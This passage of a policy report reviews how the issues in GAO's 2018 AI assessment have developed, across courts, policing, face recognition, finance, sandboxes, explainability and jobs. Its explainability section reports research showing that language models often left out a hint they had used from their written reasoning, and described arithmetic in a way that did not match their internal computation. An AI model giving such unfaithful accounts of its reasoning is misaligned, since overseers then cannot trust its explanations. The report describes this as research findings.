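This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model was more sophisticated and whose judges were in another city. A later study of New York by Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges, while the weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. A tool might therefore help the weaker judges but hinder the better ones.

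Judges may also use scores for purposes that the designers did not intend. Judges in four large criminal courts, interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), invoked scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions while under pressure from caseloads and public scrutiny. None of these studies found anything close to a 42% fall in jailing. The plainest reason, given in RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, is that nearly all jurisdictions made the recommendations advisory and judges frequently ignored them.

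### Predictive policing

GAO consulted Jeff Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, which sold the best-known software for predicting where crime would happen. The software used past crime reports to mark small boxes on a map for officers to patrol. The best evidence in its favour is a trial in Los Angeles, published in 2015 by Brantingham and colleagues, some of whom had a stake in the company. The software's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the boxes police analysts chose, and patrols guided by the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4%.

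The results in Plainfield, New Jersey, look much worse. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime's type, place and shift. Plainfield received about 80 predictions a day, but people never reported more than 22 crimes in a day, so most predictions were bound to fail. Some may also have matched crimes that nobody reported. The software could still have done better than an analyst, but a hit rate this low gives an officer little reason to drive to a particular box. Plainfield's police said they never used the software to direct patrols.

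The profile also cited a warning from civil rights groups that such systems could concentrate policing in communities of color (p. 76). In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol's predictions disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods in 38 cities.

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. Santa Cruz, where the company was based, banned predictive policing the same year, and Oakland followed in 2021. PredPol, the leading company in the field, renamed itself Geolitica, saying in a press release that "predictive policing" had come to include activities with which it was "not aligned", such as face recognition. It closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers but told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction code. SoundThinking already had a rival product, Resource Router. According to slides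 from the National Academies, that product was still in operation, so other police departments still buy predictions.

### Face recognition

A face recognition system measures features of a face, compares them with those in stored photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. The result is a list of more and less likely matches, not a yes or no (p. 74). GAO warned that a system might be better at identifying people from the racial group that dominated its training photographs (p. 76). It also relayed a proposal from Georgetown University's privacy centre that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should test regularly for bias.

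NIST did so in December 2019, when it published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs. In deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups when searching a database, so the risk of unequal error rates in police searches depends largely on which product the police buy.

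Accuracy has improved a lot since then, but the gap remains. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on the software that police used to search their national database. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

Even an accurate face recognition system can lead police to the wrong person, because it returns the closest faces in its database even when the culprit's is not there. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a search matched a blurry security image to his driving licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Detroit settled with him in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United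 States after face recognition searches. In most of them, police had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. By contrast, judges setting bail gave their software too little weight for it to change much.

In a 2021 follow-up audit, GAO found that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers used face recognition. Fourteen of the 20 used systems belonging to others, and 13 of those 14 did not track which ones their staff were using. In a 2023 audit, GAO reported that seven agencies had begun using commercial or nonprofit services without requiring any training, and had run about 60,000 searches with no training requirement in place.

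Experts told GAO that it might become possible to identify people in live video (p. 78). In New Orleans, a private network of cameras sent police automatic alerts about wanted people from 2023 until the police chief paused them in 2025, although a city ordinance allowed searches only in particular investigations. London's police use live matching openly. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than 3 million faces, made 962 arrests and counted 10 false alerts. One participant objected that such surveillance could violate people's rights to speak and assemble freely (p. 41), which would be a concern even if the system made no mistakes.

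### Inspecting the code

Software that produces trial evidence raises a related problem. Probabilistic genotyping programs estimate how strongly a mixed or tiny DNA sample points to a particular person. They did not use AI in 2018, but one participant expected that they might, and argued that defendants who cannot see the source code cannot properly challenge the evidence (pp. 31–32). A California appeals court had already overturned an order to disclose one program's code, while a federal judge in New York had unsealed another's.

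Courts continued to disagree about whether defendants should see the code behind evidence used against them. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code of TrueAllele, a commercial program, under conditions that protected the company's secrets. A year later New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on TrueAllele even though the defence had not seen the code. Mark Takano, a California congressman, has repeatedly introduced a bill to stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold such code from defendants, but Congress has not passed it. New Jersey's approach seems better, since it lets an expert look for errors without revealing the code to competitors.

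### Finance: advice, fraud and surveillance

One forum participant said AI's effects in finance were "overwhelmingly positive" because it made services cheaper and more widely available (p. 23). The finance profile (pp. 80–87) is more restrained. Firms were using chatbots to answer customers, automated advisers to suggest investments, and machine learning to look for fraud and money laundering.

All of these uses spread. By 2023 the ten largest US banks all had chatbots, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which also received complaints from customers who could not get past the chatbots to reach a person. Securities regulators had told GAO that automated advisers must obey the same rules as human ones (p. 86), and they enforced those rules. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million because their automated adviser had kept part of clients'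 money in cash, which earned income for Schwab, without properly disclosing the cost to clients.

GAO also described a prototype from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, for detecting "spoofing" (p. 83). Spoofers place orders they don't intend to complete, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. FINRA has since begun regularly using machine learning to detect spoofing. It also now has the detailed record of US share and options trading that regulators were still building in 2018.

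Better monitoring tools do not help if a bank chooses not to monitor its transactions. TD Bank held down spending on compliance and left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. In 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering.

In May 2025 GAO published *Use and Oversight in Financial Services*, an ordinary review with a recommendation rather than a technology assessment. Most regulators told GAO that their existing powers were generally sufficient, CU Times (2025) reported. The exception was the agency that supervises credit unions, which lacked detailed guidance on managing the risks of models and had no power to examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on. GAO also warned that AI could "amplify" existing risks such as unfair lending, according to Route Fifty's *AI use in financial services could add to bias risks, GAO warns* (2025).

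### Lending

Regulators told GAO that banks were reluctant to use AI for loans because of fair-lending law, which GAO described as prohibiting discrimination "whether intentional or not" (p. 86). A lender can break such a law through disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. One participant argued that lenders' fear of breaking the law kept poorer people from getting loans, because lenders kept using conventional FICO credit scores, which work badly for anyone with little credit history (p. 40).

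There is evidence for that view. In 2019, Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning and data such as education and employment, reported to the CFPB that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The figures came from the company and concern personal loans.

Research on mortgages is less encouraging. A 2022 study in the *Journal of Finance* by Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared machine learning with older statistical methods on millions of US loans. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to gain from its use. A more flexible model separates safe from risky borrowers more sharply, and the borrowers newly identified as risky were disproportionately Black and Hispanic. Lenders may therefore help people with little credit history by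 using more data about them, but not necessarily by analyzing the same data with a more flexible model.

The law has changed more than the evidence. In 2018 GAO treated disparate impact as a settled part of fair-lending law, but in 2025 it became a matter of dispute. That April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as low a priority as possible. The regulator of national banks stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July, and in November the CFPB proposed removing it from the bureau's equal-credit rules.

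Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows them, and states have their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over an AI model that the state said had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The model's inputs included the average default rate at an applicant's college.

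### Rules as computer code

Several participants thought that "regtech", the use of technology to carry out or supervise compliance, could make financial regulation cheaper to follow (pp. 39–40). One participant suggested that regulators might eventually go further and issue rules as computer code, so that firms running the code would comply automatically (p. 26). The same participant named Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as the leader in regtech.

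The Authority and the Bank of England ran pilots with banks in 2018 and 2019. They turned a few reporting requirements into code that could pull the necessary figures from a bank's data. This worked on a small scale, but banks store and define their data differently, so each had to translate its records into common terms before the code could run. The two regulators then prioritized agreeing on those terms.

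The derivatives industry got further by turning reporting rules into code itself. Its trade association, ISDA, brings banks together to agree on what the rules require, then publishes the code. BNP Paribas used it when new US reporting rules took effect in December 2022, and ISDA has since extended it to other countries' rules. Regulators still issue the rules in ordinary prose, and a bank that uses the shared code is still responsible for errors in its reports.

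## Which policy and research questions did it raise, and how have they been answered?

On pages 35 to 47, GAO describes what participants wanted from lawmakers and researchers. The four policy questions are how to get companies to share data, how to improve safety and security, how to update regulation, and which risks and ethical choices to accept. The four research topics are regulatory sandboxes, labelled data, the effects of AI on jobs and education, and computational ethics together with explainable AI. States, companies and foreign governments have since answered more of these questions than Congress has.

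### A safe space for data

Carmakers hold data that could help all of them build safer cars, but they don't want rivals to see it. Participants therefore wanted a "safe space" for sharing sensitive information (p. 35). One mentioned that researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, credited data sharing in aviation with reducing accidents. Another warned that such a space would have to start with a few manufacturers and define exactly which data it needed (p. 36).

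The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) fits that description closely. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* says that a group of carmakers, MITRE and the federal regulator began exploring how to adapt the aviation scheme in 2017, and that they formed PARTS in 2018. It started with six carmakers. MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) reports that it had 11 by 2025, which made nearly 80% of the cars and light commercial vehicles sold in the United States. The companies send their data to MITRE, which links them to police crash records. Each carmaker can see how its vehicles compare with the average, but the government sees only the combined results.

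In a study completed in January 2025, MITRE linked data on 98 million vehicles to records of 21.2 million crashes. Automatic emergency braking had cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%, and newer versions worked slightly better than older ones. Automatic braking for pedestrians had cut frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%. The larger pool of data helped PARTS measure a statistically significant effect for pedestrian braking, which it had not been able to do before.

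However, PARTS studies driver assistance, and NHTSA says only that the partnership will cover automated driving "one day". Neither Waymo nor Tesla is on the 2025 list of members. The participant who wanted proof that cars "are as safe as we think they are" (p. 35) was talking about automated cars, for which NHTSA relies on compulsory crash reports. PARTS also makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block a study. These terms are reasonable for studying whether a technology works, but they don't help NHTSA identify a company whose version works badly.

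### Labelled data

Two participants called for better labelled data, meaning examples marked with the right answer (p. 43). One participant feared that researchers would abandon difficult problems for easier ones with accessible data (p. 28).

A way around the shortage was already appearing. On 12 June 2017, less than four weeks before the forum, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer is a neural network that calculates how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others. It can process all the words of a training passage at once, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. The paper's experiments were mainly on translation and still needed sentences paired with human translations, which are a kind of label.

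A year later, OpenAI trained its first GPT model, a transformer, to predict the next word in books. Nobody had to label the text, because the right answer was the word that came next. Developers could therefore train models on almost any text they could obtain.

People's judgements still matter at a later stage of training. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judges with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. They still need people to judge medical scans, for example, or whether advice was good. The participant's fear about easy problems has therefore partly come true, since AI has advanced especially fast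 where answers are easy to check.

Participants mostly discussed intellectual property as something AI companies would want to protect, but the bigger dispute has been over those companies' use of other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors that it had downloaded pirated copies of nearly half a million books.

### Who pays for insecure products?

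One participant argued that security breaches cost much more than preventing them would, but that the people who build the systems don't pay for the breaches (p. 37). The participant suggested security ratings, modelled on the crash ratings of cars, and a framework for sharing these costs. A participant saw the opposite problem in automated driving, saying that the manufacturer bore "all of the risk and none of the benefit", even if its cars made the roads safer (p. 39). Both complaints can be right, because too little liability leaves a company with little reason to make its product secure, while too much may keep a useful product off the market.

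Security ratings have made limited progress. Singapore has labelled smart home devices at four levels of security since 2020. The US Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary Cyber Trust Mark for such devices in 2024, but the mark has only one level, and the company leading the scheme withdrew in December 2025. Security is also harder to rate than crash protection, because someone may find a serious flaw in a product after it has been rated secure, while a car's crash performance changes little from year to year. Now that AI finds thousands of flaws, a useful rating would have to include how quickly the manufacturer repairs them.

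In 2023, the Biden administration proposed shifting more liability to software makers, but Congress did not pass a law to do so. The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, and the revised rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or certain other harms from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent.

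Participants also advised the federal government not to set standards for automated vehicles too early. One suggested issuing guidance first and later turning the best practices into standards (p. 38). States have taken a similar approach to the most powerful AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them decide much of the content.

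### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test new products under supervision without immediately having to follow all the usual rules. One participant said that financial regulators are trained to avoid risk, and that small experiments would let them try new products and new ways of regulating (p. 43).

More than fifty countries now have regulatory sandboxes for finance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Much of the work on AI sandboxes is still at the planning stage. The EU's AI Act required every member state to have one by August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date). The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease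 risks for innovators* (2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, which encourage joint guidance on how to evaluate them.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. Under the bill, a company could apply for a two-year exemption from particular federal regulations and renew it up to four times. If an agency refused, the White House science office could overrule it. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) explains that the bill would neither let anyone waive federal statutes nor take away consumers' existing rights to sue. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the bill, described it in September 2026 as a mechanism for "broad federal deregulation". The participant in 2017 wanted regulators to experiment, but this bill could let the White House force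 an experiment on a regulator that thought it unsafe. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

Texas has an AI sandbox, and Utah's has been running since 2024. Utah's most controversial test involves Doctronic, an AI system that has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because the test was still in its first phase.

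Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and screen patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal. The company would also have to delete a claim in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office also wanted to lift a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The regulator therefore found and addressed problems while the experiment was small. But the concerns about the drugs came from public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, and regulators could have read the terms of service before the test began.

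Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reported that early results suggested the programme was working. Results from the first phase can show how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what happens to patients when it acts alone. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that in October Utah announced more medical pilots and brought in outside evaluators.

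Better evidence comes from the UK's sandbox for financial firms. In a 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering the sandbox, relative to firms that had not entered. This is a clear benefit to the firms, but it is not evidence that customers were better protected or that regulators wrote better rules.

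### Current practice, not perfection

The argument for comparing AI with what people do now was raised about courts and police, but it applies to AI in general. One participant said the baseline should be "current practice, not perfection" (p. 41), but conceded that current practice is poorly understood. Another said this was true of driving because the data on how people drive are mostly proprietary (p. 42). A third suggested working with insurers, and a fourth replied that the data would need context, because a record of hard braking doesn't show whether the driver was careless or had just avoided a child.

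The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy used the baseline argument to decide whether Doctronic must see a patient's full medical record. The office argued that many human prescribers don't see one either. Pharmacists in most states can give certain emergency refills from the dispensing history alone, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals in batches. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it.

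The memo also shows that how the AI is judged depends heavily on the baseline. The office acknowledged that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. It also admitted that emergency prescribing is a poor comparison, because emergency doctors can examine the patient, and that records matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic treats. The AI has less information than a patient's own doctor, but it may be a large improvement over having no doctor at all, which is the situation of roughly one in five Utah adults by one estimate in the memo.

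Lawmakers can also set a stricter standard than the average human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could be safer than average and still fail the British test. The stricter standard seems better where good human performance is easy to describe, though it may delay a technology that would already save lives.

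### Can AI explain itself?

Some participants said that an AI system needs to explain its actions before people can understand, appropriately trust and manage it (p. 32). DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading explanations could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The researchers found no single method that suited everyone, since an engineer looking for a fault needs a different explanation from someone the system has turned down.

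Language models created a new difficulty because their fluent explanations may be false. In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Researchers can also look inside a model. In another 2025 study, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer instead described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can therefore sometimes explain a simple decision in detail, but this is far from the routine inspection that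 participants hoped for.

Businesses have asked for the opposite. Kraus writes that the Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing the rule that US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit. The rule limits the use of AI models that are hard to understand, as it should when a lender can't explain a refusal.

### Whose ethics?

GAO uses the term "computational ethics" for the ethics or moral behaviour of AI software. One participant said that designers cannot anticipate everything that might go wrong, so they would have to build ethical systems that can reason "without being told explicitly what to do" (p. 46). After a mistake, such a system might compare the expected costs and benefits with the actual ones and adjust.

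OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, which is close to the participant's view. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also favours judgement over detailed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create biological weapons. Both documents are written in ordinary prose, not as a method for calculating costs and benefits. When a model behaves badly, it is mainly the company that works out why and changes the text or the training.

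Another participant objected that developers may hold values that are incompatible with the rest of society or don't represent the people who will use their systems (p. 47). Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. The resulting principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec and made some changes to it. These exercises are worthwhile, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. When a company publishes its principles, outsiders can at least see which values it has chosen and object to them, which the participant could not count on in 2017.

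### Growth and jobs

One of the three outside economic forecasts GAO quoted came from Woodside Capital Partners, an investment bank, which estimated in 2017 that AI revenues would reach between $25 billion and more than $40 billion by 2025 (p. 22). Whether that was accurate depends on what counts as AI revenue. The forecast was far too low if chips count, since Nvidia sold $115 billion of data centre products, mostly for AI, in the year to January 2025. A total for companies that sell access to language models might be near or below the bottom of the range, since OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025.

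The second forecast, from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services, was that AI had the potential to double the annual growth rates of 12 developed economies by 2035 (p. 22). Accenture projected that the US economy would grow by 4.6% in 2035 with AI and 2.6% without it. Growth was about 2% in 2025, so there is no sign of a doubling yet, but nine years remain. The word "potential" also makes the forecast hard to refute, since a disappointing result could just mean that countries failed to use AI well.

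The third forecast came from a participant who cited a report by McKinsey, another consultancy. The participant said that by 2035, in the most extreme case, 51% of the tasks studied could be fully automated, but under 5% of jobs (p. 45). This combines separate findings from McKinsey's *A Future That Works* (2017). The 51% is the share of American work made up of the most automatable kinds of activity, such as processing data and predictable physical work. McKinsey's central estimate for automating half of all work activities was 2055, and 2035 was the early end of its range. The under 5% is the share of occupations that companies could automate entirely with technology that already existed in 2017, so it doesn't show how many jobs will survive until 2035. In November 2025 McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours.

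Participants disagreed about AI's overall effect on jobs, though several expected some losses. One said most 21st-century jobs would be in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (p. 45). Those fields still account for fewer than one in ten American jobs. Two others said nobody could tell which jobs AI would create, change or displace without comprehensive data (p. 44).

GAO followed this up in *Workforce Automation* (2019), which recommended that the Department of Labor find ways to track the effects of advanced technologies on workers. The department agreed. The Census Bureau now has good data on which businesses use AI. Fewer than 6% did in 2017, according to its first large survey on the subject. Since 2023 the bureau has asked businesses every two weeks, and in mid-2025 about 9% said they used AI to produce goods or services. When the bureau widened the question later that year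 to cover AI use in any business function, the figure roughly doubled, so comparisons over time need care.

Data on what happens to the workers are weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers AI in its employment projections, but its monthly survey of layoffs has not recorded whether AI caused them. Some of the best evidence comes from private records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used data from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Young software developers were among the hardest hit, which makes the advice to study technology look less safe than it did.

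The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that alone doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left these jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. A forum participant had similarly suggested that people whose jobs AI only partly automates might keep working but earn less (p. 45).

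### GAO's later work on AI

GAO soon began to set out policy options as well as report experts' views. From late 2019 to 2022 it published three technology assessments of AI in medicine, on drug development, patient care and diagnosis. Each describes the opportunities and difficulties of its policy options, which include leaving things as they are. GAO still doesn't tell lawmakers which option to choose, but it now gives them choices to compare, where the 2018 report gave them a list of topics.

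In June 2021 GAO published an accountability framework for AI, which also drew on a forum of experts. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and lists questions for auditors to ask and evidence for them to collect. Under performance, for example, an agency should document how it measures whether a system meets its goals and test the system for bias. The 2018 participants had asked how society should benchmark AI, and the framework narrows that question to individual agencies, which should show which benchmark they used.

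GAO has also audited how the government uses AI. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses, and that many of the agencies' inventories of these uses contained errors or gaps. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including recommendations to correct the inventories.
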